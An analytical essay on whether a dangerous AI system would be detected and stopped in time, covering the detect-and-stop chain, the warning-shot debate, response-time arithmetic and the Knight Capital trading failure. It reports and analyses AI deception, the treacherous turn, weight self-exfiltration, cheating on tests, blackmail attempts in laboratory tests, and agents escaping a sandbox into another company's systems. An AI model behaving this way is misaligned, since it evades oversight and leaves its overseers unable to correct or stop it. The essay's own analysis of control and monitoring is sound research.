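# Would a Dangerous AI System Be Noticed and Shut Down in Time?

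## What the assumption says and who relies on it

Many plans for developing artificial intelligence (AI) safely depend on the assumption that if an AI system seriously misbehaves, people will notice and shut it down before the harm becomes irreversible. People usually express this detect-and-stop assumption less carefully, as "we can always turn it off". Misbehaviour here means conduct that the system's developer or user did not intend and would have forbidden, regardless of any motives the system may have.

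Some public figures hold a stronger version of the everyday form than others. President Trump's version covers every future AI system. He said that people "always have something to stop them", as quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made a narrower claim while arguing that lawmakers should require monitoring instead of shutdown mechanisms. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said that AI systems are not yet at the point where they "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down. His claim is limited to the systems of 2026 and leaves open how long it will stay true.

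Both remarks are about the kill switch, which is any technical means of halting an AI system on command, from ending one session to shutting off every copy. Somebody must have a reason to use the switch first, and most of the assumption is about the steps leading up to that.

### Five premises in a chain

Written out in full, the assumption has five premises:

1. Early signs exist. The misbehaviour leaves a detectable trace while the damage is still limited.
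2. Someone sees them. A person, or a monitor (usually another AI model that checks a system's reasoning or actions and raises alerts), picks up the trace and recognises it.
3. The news reaches people with the authority to act.
4. Those people decide to stop the system, in spite of the cost and the chance of a false alarm.
5. The stop works, for every running copy.

The assumption fails if any one of its five premises fails. A company with a perfect off switch and prompt alerts could still act too late if its engineers never read the alerts or its executives argued for a week after receiving them. As an illustration, if each premise held 90% of the time and the five were independent, all five would hold together 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Each premise would have to hold about 98% of the time to raise that figure to 90%, and 99.8% of the time to raise it to 99%.

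Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the steps are independent, and they aren't. Without independence, five steps that are each 90% likely to hold could have an overall probability anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 50% if no two steps ever fail together, because the five 10% chances of failure add up, and 90% if the steps always fail together.

Some of the steps are likely to fail together, because causes such as speed strain several of them at once. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some incidents could move faster than humans make decisions, and that speed affects both detection and verification (confirming that the alarm is real). A fast incident also leaves less time to tell decision-makers and for them to decide. Capability is another common cause, because a system that can hide its conduct from a monitor may also be better able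 to get around a shutdown.

This kind of dependence raises the chain's average success rate but makes the worst case worse. The chain may work for nearly all ordinary faults but fail at three steps at once for a fast and capable system, which is where people most want it to work. A company that measured its 90% on ordinary faults would have learned little about that case.

A decent reply to all this is that the chain can be tried more than once. A monitor with a 50% chance of catching some misbehaviour on any given day has a 97% chance of catching it within five days, provided that the daily chances are independent and that five days are available. The chances may not be independent, because a blind spot on Monday tends to be there on Tuesday. Whether there is enough time depends on the response time and the point of no return. The response time runs from the first detectable sign of misbehaviour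 to the moment the system has stopped. The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent the catastrophe, even if the harm has not yet appeared. The assumption requires the system to stop before that point.

### Turing's switch and Wiener's objection

As early as 15 May 1951, in the BBC radio talk "Can Digital Computers Think?", the mathematician Alan Turing said that even if people could keep intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", humans ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. His subject was human pride, and he granted only in passing that the switch might work. Using it this way would require somebody to know which moments are strategic. In another talk from about the same time, Turing sounded less sure of the switch and expected the machines at some stage "to take control".

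Nine years later Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, focused mainly on whether people would know in time to intervene. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a popular attitude that machines must always remain open to human interference because people build them. Wiener thought this attitude should be rejected entirely.

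His argument starts from the fact that machines act much faster than people over some range of tasks. People may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but they can reach that understanding long after the machine has finished, when criticism changes nothing. Control also depends on feedback, so it requires information as well as the power to act. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients' muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but they cannot stand up because they cannot sense where their limbs are. In the terms used here, ataxia corresponds to missing or unseen signs (the first two premises), and paralysis to a broken switch (the fifth). With a machine that is faster than its operators, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

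One of his examples doesn't depend on an intelligent machine. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output. The owner apparently has a working off switch, but goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener had little evidence about learning machines. His best example was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, but his point about feedback doesn't depend on it. He concluded that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Nobody yet knows how to get the purpose right in advance, which is the main alternative to detecting and stopping a dangerous system, so developers rely on noticing and correcting problems. The second *International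 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, as an open scientific problem.

### How developers make, test and run a frontier model

How these systems work determines what there is to notice and what there is to switch off. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, partly by rewarding outputs the developer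 wants and penalising others. No one writes out the model's behaviour as instructions at any stage, and developers cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce, so they have to examine the model to find out.

The finished model is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. A company normally runs many copies at once. Axios reported that there is no red button or single plug to pull, because a powerful system runs across many machines and turning off one server leaves the others running.

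Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is text in which the model reasons before it acts. A monitor can read this text, so it is an obvious place to look for early signs of danger. Developers also run models as agents, in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that the model takes many steps without a person approving each one. These runs have quickly become longer. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. By July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described models whose actions may take hours, days or weeks.

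Developers test models partly in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments meant to contain the effects of a test. They also deploy models internally, which means using them within the company, including in training and testing, whether or not the public has access. Outsiders know very little about systems at this stage, so early in a model's working life the company is often the only party able to see early signs of danger. During that period, the second and third premises depend on that company's monitors and management.

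### Who relies on it

The companies rely on the assumption most directly, through an approach called iterative deployment, in which they release a model to a limited group, watch what happens, correct what goes wrong, and then widen access. The argument for this approach is that no set of tests can reveal everything a model will do in real use, so developers have to learn some of it after release.

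OpenAI's statement of July 2026 describes an example. The company had built a model for very long tasks, the one that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, and allowed limited, monitored use of it internally. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging single actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. The company wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

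All five premises held in that case, which counts in the assumption's favour. However, the evidence is a company's account of its own success, and it gives no detection rates. Conditions were also favourable, with few users, close monitoring and failures that everyone survived. Even so, before OpenAI stopped it, the model posted some results on a public site that it had been told to post only to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but outsiders had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own work. The method, a way to train small language models faster, was harmless, but halting the model could not undo its publication.

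Correcting AI systems after release also requires failures small enough to learn from. Whether dangerous systems would produce such warning shots, which visibly reveal a danger without causing a catastrophe, is a separate question. It became more pressing that same July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Legislators have proposed bills that address individual premises. In the US Congress, Giella reports, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a way to suspend them, and would let federal officials step in when a system is causing harm. That addresses the fifth premise and part of the fourth. Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for tracking and monitoring agents in real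 time, which relates mainly to the second premise. Even if a law secured one of these premises, the assumption could still fail because of another.

Some experts rely on the assumption when they judge how worried to be. Bengio and colleagues report that those who find catastrophic outcomes implausible argue either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. The second argument is detect-and-stop, which is unnecessary for preventing catastrophes if the first argument is sound.

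Even people who plan for the worst tend to set aside the early premises. Gruetzemacher divides the handling of a runaway system into detection, verification, response and recovery, but his study doesn't cover the first two. He says response should work even when detection works badly, and suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than lesser ones. That is plausible, but an incident can also be easy to detect because it is already far advanced.

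### Loss of control, and failures with no second try

Most of these plans are concerned with loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define this as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Ordinary misbehaviour doesn't meet this definition. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved, for example, but the company could pause it throughout.

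Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and the definition covers very different outcomes. Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible." In the first case, people can still contain the system, though perhaps with terrible consequences. His most severe class of response includes shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic side effects. If control is impossible to regain, no response would work, and only preparation made beforehand could have helped. Humanity might then go extinct, or it might survive indefinitely at the margins, without a say in what happens.

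Gruetzemacher's category of accidental loss of control includes the possibility that a society might depend on AI systems so heavily that it could not collectively decide to shut them off. People who picture a rogue machine tend to overlook this case. Everyone could see the warning signs and the switches might all work, but the fourth premise would still be false.

How reliable the chain from detection to shutdown must be depends on whether people could recover from a failure. A large failure might kill many people and cost billions, but the survivors can investigate, repair the damage and change the rules, which leaves them better placed to detect and stop the next dangerous system. A chain that usually works may be worth having against failures of this kind. But it has to work every time to prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's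 power to shape its own future, because nobody would be in a position to correct the mistake afterwards. A chain that worked in 99% of incidents, each independent of the rest, would have only a 37% chance of working in all of a hundred incidents.

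## Whether a catastrophe would be preceded by smaller, visible failures

If small, visible failures come first, a company doesn't have to get detection and shutdown right on its first serious try. It can find the weak step in the chain while mistakes still do little damage. If a system gives no such warning, the five premises would get their first real test when a catastrophe was already at stake, and the company would have no later chance to fix whatever failed.

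### The case for expecting warnings

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger started a long argument about this in 2020 with his post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. He thought people were unlikely to get a warning shot for deception. A deceptive system here is one that behaves well while its developers train and check it but would act against them given a good enough opportunity. Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be very alike, perhaps sharing nearly all their weights, so if one was deceptive, the others probably would be too, and they could coordinate to turn on people at the same moment.

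Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied in the comments that this story requires a sudden jump. AI systems as a group would have to go from barely managing any deception to carrying out a coordinated takeover, without first deceiving people about something smaller. Shah saw no reason to expect such a jump if capabilities grow gradually.

He also questioned why a system inclined to deceive people should be good at hiding it. An early system could try to deceive people and do it badly, for instance by reporting that it had finished a task while leaving the unfinished files where anyone could find them.

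Shah also made a comparison with people. Human fraudsters mostly want something smaller than world domination, such as money, and many of them are caught. Someone who applied the argument for patient AI systems to people would wrongly conclude that nobody deceives anybody until they are able to take over the world. Shah imagined an AI system that tricks a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money, which would be a warning shot even though the trick worked.

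Two features of current AI development strengthen his case. Developers replace their models often, so a system whose successor will have different goals has a reason to act early, even if it will probably fail. Models' abilities are also uneven. A model can be excellent at writing software but poor at judging how closely people are watching it, and a system that misjudges its chances will sometimes act too soon.

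### The replies of Hubinger and Kokotajlo

Hubinger answered that his argument required only coordination, not a jump. He agreed that the threat of replacement could force a deceptive system to act before it was ready. But he argued that if all the systems have similar goals, the existing system loses little by waiting, even if it is replaced. He presumed that developers would discover during training any systems too clumsy to hide their deception, and would not deploy them.

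The presumption that developers would not deploy a model after finding deceptive behaviour in tests has not held up well. Developers have since seen such behaviour in models that they released or kept on the market, including versions of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude. They had reasons for doing so, since the behaviour was rare and the test scenarios were contrived.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, made a more general argument in the thread. He distinguished the ability to take over the world from the abilities to deceive and to know whether a takeover would succeed. All three could improve smoothly. But if systems can deceive and judge their chances before they are able to take over, the first attempt will probably succeed. His example was a ship's captain who suspects a mutiny. Sensible mutineers keep quiet until there are enough of them to win, so the captain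 may see no failed mutiny before the successful one, even though nothing about the crew changed suddenly.

Shah agreed that people might never see an AI system try to take over the world and fail, but he didn't think this mattered much, because he expected lesser warnings to occur and to work. Kokotajlo thought the lesser warnings would make people only moderately more cautious. Much of what looked like a disagreement about AI systems was therefore about how people would respond to warnings.

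Some of it was also about the word. Kokotajlo had at first been thinking of events in which somebody dies or millions of dollars disappear. Hubinger required a deployed model to cause obvious harm in the real world, and compared the alternative to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory without ever having had Chernobyl. Shah counted anything that could bring experts to agree, including behaviour that developers catch in training. To settle what they actually expected, Kokotajlo asked for numbers, and Shah gave these:

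| Kind of warning shot | One of Shah's examples | Shah's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with little effect on caution | A robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball | Already happened |
| Minor, with some actual damage | An assistant falsely claims it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, with a lot of damage | An AI system blows up a building and hides its plan from everyone | 60% |
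| Strong | An AI system tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

These figures assume that capabilities grow without jumps and that nobody has solved the underlying problem by the time systems able to do that much damage are in wide use. Shah also noted that a catastrophe is more likely in worlds where no warning came, so warnings should be less common in worlds that end in catastrophe than the table shows.

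Something close to what the moderate row describes has since happened. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. A person who did the last two would be committing crimes. These incidents count against Hubinger's expectation that there would be no warning at all. They have less bearing on Kokotajlo's mutineers, who would wait for a better moment, because these agents broke into companies while their developers could still shut them down.

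### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an earlier version of Kokotajlo's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he described the "treacherous turn". A weak AI system with goals its makers would reject has a reason to cooperate, because they would otherwise alter it or switch it off. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at recognising this, so its behaviour may improve. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it loses that reason and no longer cooperates.

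People could then learn very little from a spotless record, since a safe system and a dangerous one waiting for its chance would both produce it. Bostrom added that experience could even mislead people. If early self-driving cars and military drones had accidents and smarter versions had fewer, people would learn from a long run of real evidence that smarter systems are safer. That would hold until a system turned against people. A researcher at Google DeepMind made a similar point in July 2026, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He wrote that developers can test whether a system behaves well, but "we cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

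*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people, would give no warning shots. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue for halting frontier AI development, also doubt that weaker systems would give proportionate ones. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human don't travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

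A treacherous turn is difficult for a system to carry out, however. The system needs a goal that survives retraining, knowledge that people are checking on it, and a fair estimate of its own strength. Every copy also has to keep up the act across millions of conversations and tasks, and a single lapse could expose it. But developers make such a turn more likely whenever they train away the misbehaviour they can see, because the misbehaviour they can't see remains.

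A failure can also become visible too late to serve as a warning. Suppose a system copies its weights to computers that nobody is monitoring and then does nothing unusual for months. Once the copy is running, the company can no longer stop the system by shutting down its own machines, so the point of no return may already have passed while the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. This makes it risky to wait for conclusive proof of the danger. An AI system running independently on stolen computing power would convince many sceptics, but by then they might be able to do little about it.

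### Failures with no single event to notice

The discussion so far assumes that an AI system deliberately acts against people, but Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) describes a catastrophe in which none has to. Machine learning works well for goals that people can measure, so companies and governments would use it to raise reported satisfaction or lower reported crime. These numbers would improve but become less accurate measures of whether people were actually satisfied or safe. Over the years, people would find it harder to understand what the systems were doing or to change course, and they would lose control gradually rather than on a particular day.

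The second half of the essay describes systems that gain influence by being useful. The breakdown comes later and more abruptly, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, when many automated systems fail together. Christiano expected people to be generally aware of this risk beforehand, but thought they might not manage an expensive response without a clear warning shot. He added that if they fixed small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one. Good everyday safety work could therefore prevent the events that Shah was counting on.

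Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the slow version to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI systems take over those roles, ordinary people lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. This can happen without any system scheming or breaking a rule. Each replacement makes sense to the person who orders it, and anyone who holds back loses ground to a competitor. This is one route to the accidental loss of control that Gruetzemacher described, in which a society depends on AI too heavily to agree to turn it off.

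A slow failure leaves more time to respond, and many people would be measuring it, but climate change suggests that this isn't enough. Scientists detected the warming decades ago and reported it to governments through an institution set up for that purpose, yet emissions kept rising. The first three premises in the chain held, but the fourth mostly didn't. A monitor that flags individual actions wouldn't help much with a slow failure either, since somebody might have wanted each action.

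### A simple model of which comes first

For failures that do consist of attempts, a little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a system repeatedly makes harmful attempts. Each one fails visibly with probability *v* and succeeds irreversibly with probability *s*. Otherwise nothing happens that anyone notices, and the system tries again. The chance that a visible failure comes before an irreversible success is

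*v* + (1 − *v* − *s*)*v* + (1 − *v* − *s*)²*v* + … = *v* / (*v* + *s*).

The first term is the chance of a visible failure on the first attempt, the second is the chance of an uneventful first attempt and a visible failure on the second, and so on. Only the ratio of *v* to *s* matters. A clumsy system with *v* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.01 would fail visibly first 95% of the time (0.2/0.21). A system that waits for a good opportunity might have *v* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.5, and would do so only 2% of the time (0.01/0.51). These invented numbers illustrate how Shah and Bostrom can both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions about different systems.

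The model's most important simplification is that *v* and *s* never change. Suppose the system starts out clumsy but improves, so that with each attempt *v* halves and *s* doubles until success is certain. The chance of a visible failure coming first drops from 95% to about 34%. If the same halving and doubling takes ten attempts instead of one, the chance is about 87%. Capabilities therefore have to grow slowly relative to how often systems misbehave, not just gradually over time, for the clumsy period to contain enough attempts to produce a warning. This is quite possible when many copies make many attempts, but a patient system by definition makes few.

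The chance of a warning next time also depends on how developers respond to a visible failure. Finding and repairing the cause lowers *s*, but training away only the visible symptom lowers *v* and leaves *s* unchanged. If *v* falls from 0.2 to 0.02 while *s* stays at 0.01, the chance of a warning drops from 95% to 67%. The company would probably record this as a safety improvement, because it would see a tenth as many failures per attempt.

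Nobody can estimate *v* from the historical record either, because people can count the attempts they noticed but don't know how many they missed. We would expect to see a hundred visible failures if many systems were all clumsy, but also if one patient system were among them. The model also treats all failures as alike, although engineers may learn little about a system that hides its goals from one that hacks a company to improve its test score.

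Finally, *v* is the chance that a failure is visible. Somebody still has to see it in time, understand it and act.

### What makes a warning persuasive

An event has to surprise people to change their minds. Anyone who already expects AI-assisted hacking learns little from one more hack, and if the attacks worsen gradually, none of them may come as a surprise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI escape attempts to follow the same pattern. They think the first attempts will be too weak to alarm anyone, somewhat better ones will seem familiar, and by the time one succeeds it will be too late to respond.

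People also have to be able to attribute the harm to AI. This is easy when a company announces that its own agents broke into another company, but it would be much harder after a pandemic. Researchers still dispute where COVID-19 came from. To blame an AI system for a future outbreak, they would have to establish both where the pathogen came from and that a chatbot had made a real difference to whoever created it.

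Even a surprising harm with an obvious cause can push policy in the wrong direction. It will make developers more careful only if the public reacts against their risk-taking. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was the wrong people having the technology, and that they must now rush to build better AI to defend against pandemics. Cyberattacks invite the same response, because a model that can break into software can also help defenders find vulnerabilities before attackers do. After an AI-assisted attack, a bank is more likely to buy AI for its defence than to campaign for less AI.

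Near misses are especially ambiguous. Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, observes that people can respond to one by taking the danger seriously or by concluding that it was exaggerated, since nothing bad happened. His example is the Cold War's close calls with nuclear weapons, which some people treat as evidence that the weapons nearly destroyed cities and others as evidence that the safeguards worked.

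Yudkowsky and Soares think COVID shows how a society can fail to act on even a huge warning. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about lab leaks and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Whether or not a leak caused the pandemic, one might have expected the possibility alone to end the riskiest experiments, which few scientists conduct. But as of August 2025 that research continued largely unrestricted around the world, and the subject had become more politicised. They contrast this with the invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some American officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them the chance, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. On this view, a warning mostly empowers people who already have a plan.

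Learning from a warning also requires some understanding of what failed. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They could do this because they had designed every part. When an AI company's model misbehaves, the company usually can't trace the behaviour to a specific faulty part, so it retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. In the arithmetic above, this is the case where *v* falls but *s* may not.

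By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares could point to many early warning signs. Models had cheated on programming tasks, pretended to share their developers' aims and, in laboratory tests, tried to blackmail their operators or copy themselves elsewhere. They recall people saying around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI were ever seen lying to its creators or trying to escape. When this happened, they write, humanity's response was "more or less, a collective shrug". They think this was partly because each case looked mild, since the behaviour was rare, occurred in artificial settings and might have been role-play.

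### The reaction in the summer of 2026

Not every visible failure has been ignored. In late July 2026, about a week after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

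Chief scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. More than 1,200 people signed within days. According to a tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

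The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates alone does badly. Soares thought the wording was far too soft, and complained that "emerging risks" could refer equally to agents that hack other companies and to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought this was the right choice because it let more people sign.

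It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused. The statement doesn't mention it, and Anthropic's endorsement cited the company's June research on AI systems that improve themselves. Many signatories were evidently worried before July. But several people commenting at the time connected the two, and Mowshowitz wrote that the break-in had changed his view of whether it was too early to slow development. He also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described partially halting work there to deal with the misalignment problems.

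Kokotajlo raised his estimate of how wisely people would handle AI, largely because of the statement. That is some evidence for Shah's side of their old disagreement, since the events of that summer were much less serious than a failed takeover and still moved many influential people.

Politicians referred to the incidents more directly. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Josh Gottheimer cited models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations, and called for mandatory rules. A month later, the sponsors of three state AI laws described the agents' behaviour as "a warning shot to us all" in a New York State Assembly statement.

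In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond the employees' request and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. The first concern Amodei listed was that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports his warning that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

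A September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted development to slow down but not stop. In an October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Neither result shows that the incidents changed anyone's mind, because people had other reasons to dislike the pace, such as worries about jobs.

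Doubts about attribution and motive appeared within weeks. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, from mid-September, reports in a headline that China dismissed the campaign as a "Cold War tactic". In October a journalist, Higgins (2026), argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that observers had panicked because they believed the industry's own stories about how powerful its agents are. According to Higgins, OpenAI just hadn't restricted the agents properly, and they followed a logical path to an outside server. He is right that companies profit from making their products sound formidable, but his explanation isn't very reassuring. An agent that reaches another company's systems because its developer failed to contain it is still out of its developer's control.

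By the end of November the debate was about how much to slow down, no longer whether to. In a second essay Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He argued that this is far longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. Amodei did write that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which leaves the company to judge what evidence would be enough.

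## How quickly people would have to act

Slowing AI development, the subject of the debate at the end of 2026, would give researchers more years to make systems safe. But once a running system misbehaves, its operators may have only hours or minutes to respond, and the outcome depends on whether they act faster than the damage spreads.

Their response time has four parts. Someone has to detect the misbehaviour, verify that the alarm is real, decide what to do, and stop the system. Deciding includes the time it takes to reach a person with the authority to decide. If *W* is the window between the first detectable sign and the point of no return, the detect-and-stop assumption requires that

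*t*(detect) + *t*(verify) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop) < *W*.

Response time includes any time an alert goes unread. Suppose a company takes 2 hours to notice a problem, 6 to verify it, 15 to decide what to do and 1 to stop the system, for a total of 24 hours. An instant kill switch would save only one hour. The company could save far more by settling in advance who decides and on what evidence.

Nuclear regulators use almost the same condition. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets it out as a timeline. Operators must finish acting before the last moment at which a safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. That deadline comes before the accident because the safety system takes time to work. The guide calls for cautious estimates and a check on whether a short delay would make the outcome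 abruptly worse.

Engineers can use a model of an industrial plant to calculate how long people have to act, but nobody has a comparable model for an AI system that is out of control. After an incident, investigators can measure how long people took to respond, as they can for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. It is harder to measure how long people had, because an incident they survived shows only that they had enough time on that occasion.

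### When harm keeps doubling

If harm doubles every τ hours, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/τ) during a response time of *T* hours:

| Response time | Doubling every 24 hours | Doubling every 6 hours | Doubling every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.03 times | 1.12 times | 2 times |
| 12 hours | 1.4 times | 4 times | 4,096 times |
| 24 hours | 2 times | 16 times | about 17 million times |

A 24-hour response might be fast enough in the first two columns, but it would be far too slow in the third. With hourly doubling, the company in the example would halve the final harm by installing an instant switch. Cutting its decision time from 15 hours to 1 would reduce the harm by a factor of about 16,000 (2¹⁴).

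By the same formula, people have τ × log₂*K* hours to act if harm becomes irreversible at *K* times its initial size. With hourly doubling, that is about 10 hours when *K* is a thousand and 20 hours when *K* is a million, so a society that could absorb a thousand times more harm would gain only about 10 hours. Slowing the growth helps more, since a doubling time of six hours instead of one gives people six times as long to act.

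In practice, such fast growth would end once an AI system had taken all the existing hardware it could reach. To copy itself, the system needs computers with enough memory and specialised chips, and a network that can carry its weights, which make up a very large file. If it spreads by breaking into machines, it eventually runs out of vulnerable ones, and defenders repair some of those it has taken. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that a runaway system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. Software can spread in hours, but building data centres and power stations takes much longer.

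These limits cap the damage, but they don't necessarily give people more time. Suppose a system starts on one machine, can spread to 100,000, and doubles every hour at first. If its growth slows smoothly as the free machines run out (a logistic curve), it holds half of the 100,000 after about 17 hours and more than 99% after 24. A team that needed a full day to respond would act only after the system had taken almost every machine it could reach.

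Delay also makes the system harder to stop. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped its developer's control but still depends on computers that people can identify. Shutting down one facility might be enough at that stage. Later, governments might have to cut networks across whole countries, and each more severe step would need approval from a higher level. Slow detection can therefore make both the decision and the shutdown take longer.

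Some harms happen all at once instead of growing over time. A system might publish a dangerous file or send out its own weights before people could respond, so the company would have to block the action beforehand.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Ordinary software has already acted faster than its operators could respond. One case was a failure at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated the failure, and the account below comes from its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

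In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched this function on. Knight had also moved the counter the function used to detect when an order was complete, so the function would keep sending orders indefinitely if activated.

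At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending automated e-mails that referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the name of the old function. The system sent 97 of these e-mails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, the faulty server started turning a small number of customer orders into millions of new ones. Senior staff immediately saw a large volume of positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. But that account collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected it to any automatic control. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind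 when trading was heavy.

Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to run the old function too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the opening, the router had made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

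Counted from the first e-mail, the response took about two and a quarter hours. Nobody acted on the available warning sign during the first 89 minutes, before the runaway trading began. After the market opened, people noticed the problem almost at once but did not verify it and decide what to do quickly enough. They tried to diagnose and repair the router before disconnecting it. Knight had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned, and the SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect such a system. Disconnecting the router seems to have been easier than deciding to do it. At the average rate of loss, a halt after five minutes would have cost Knight about $50 million.

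Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but hadn't built one for the router.

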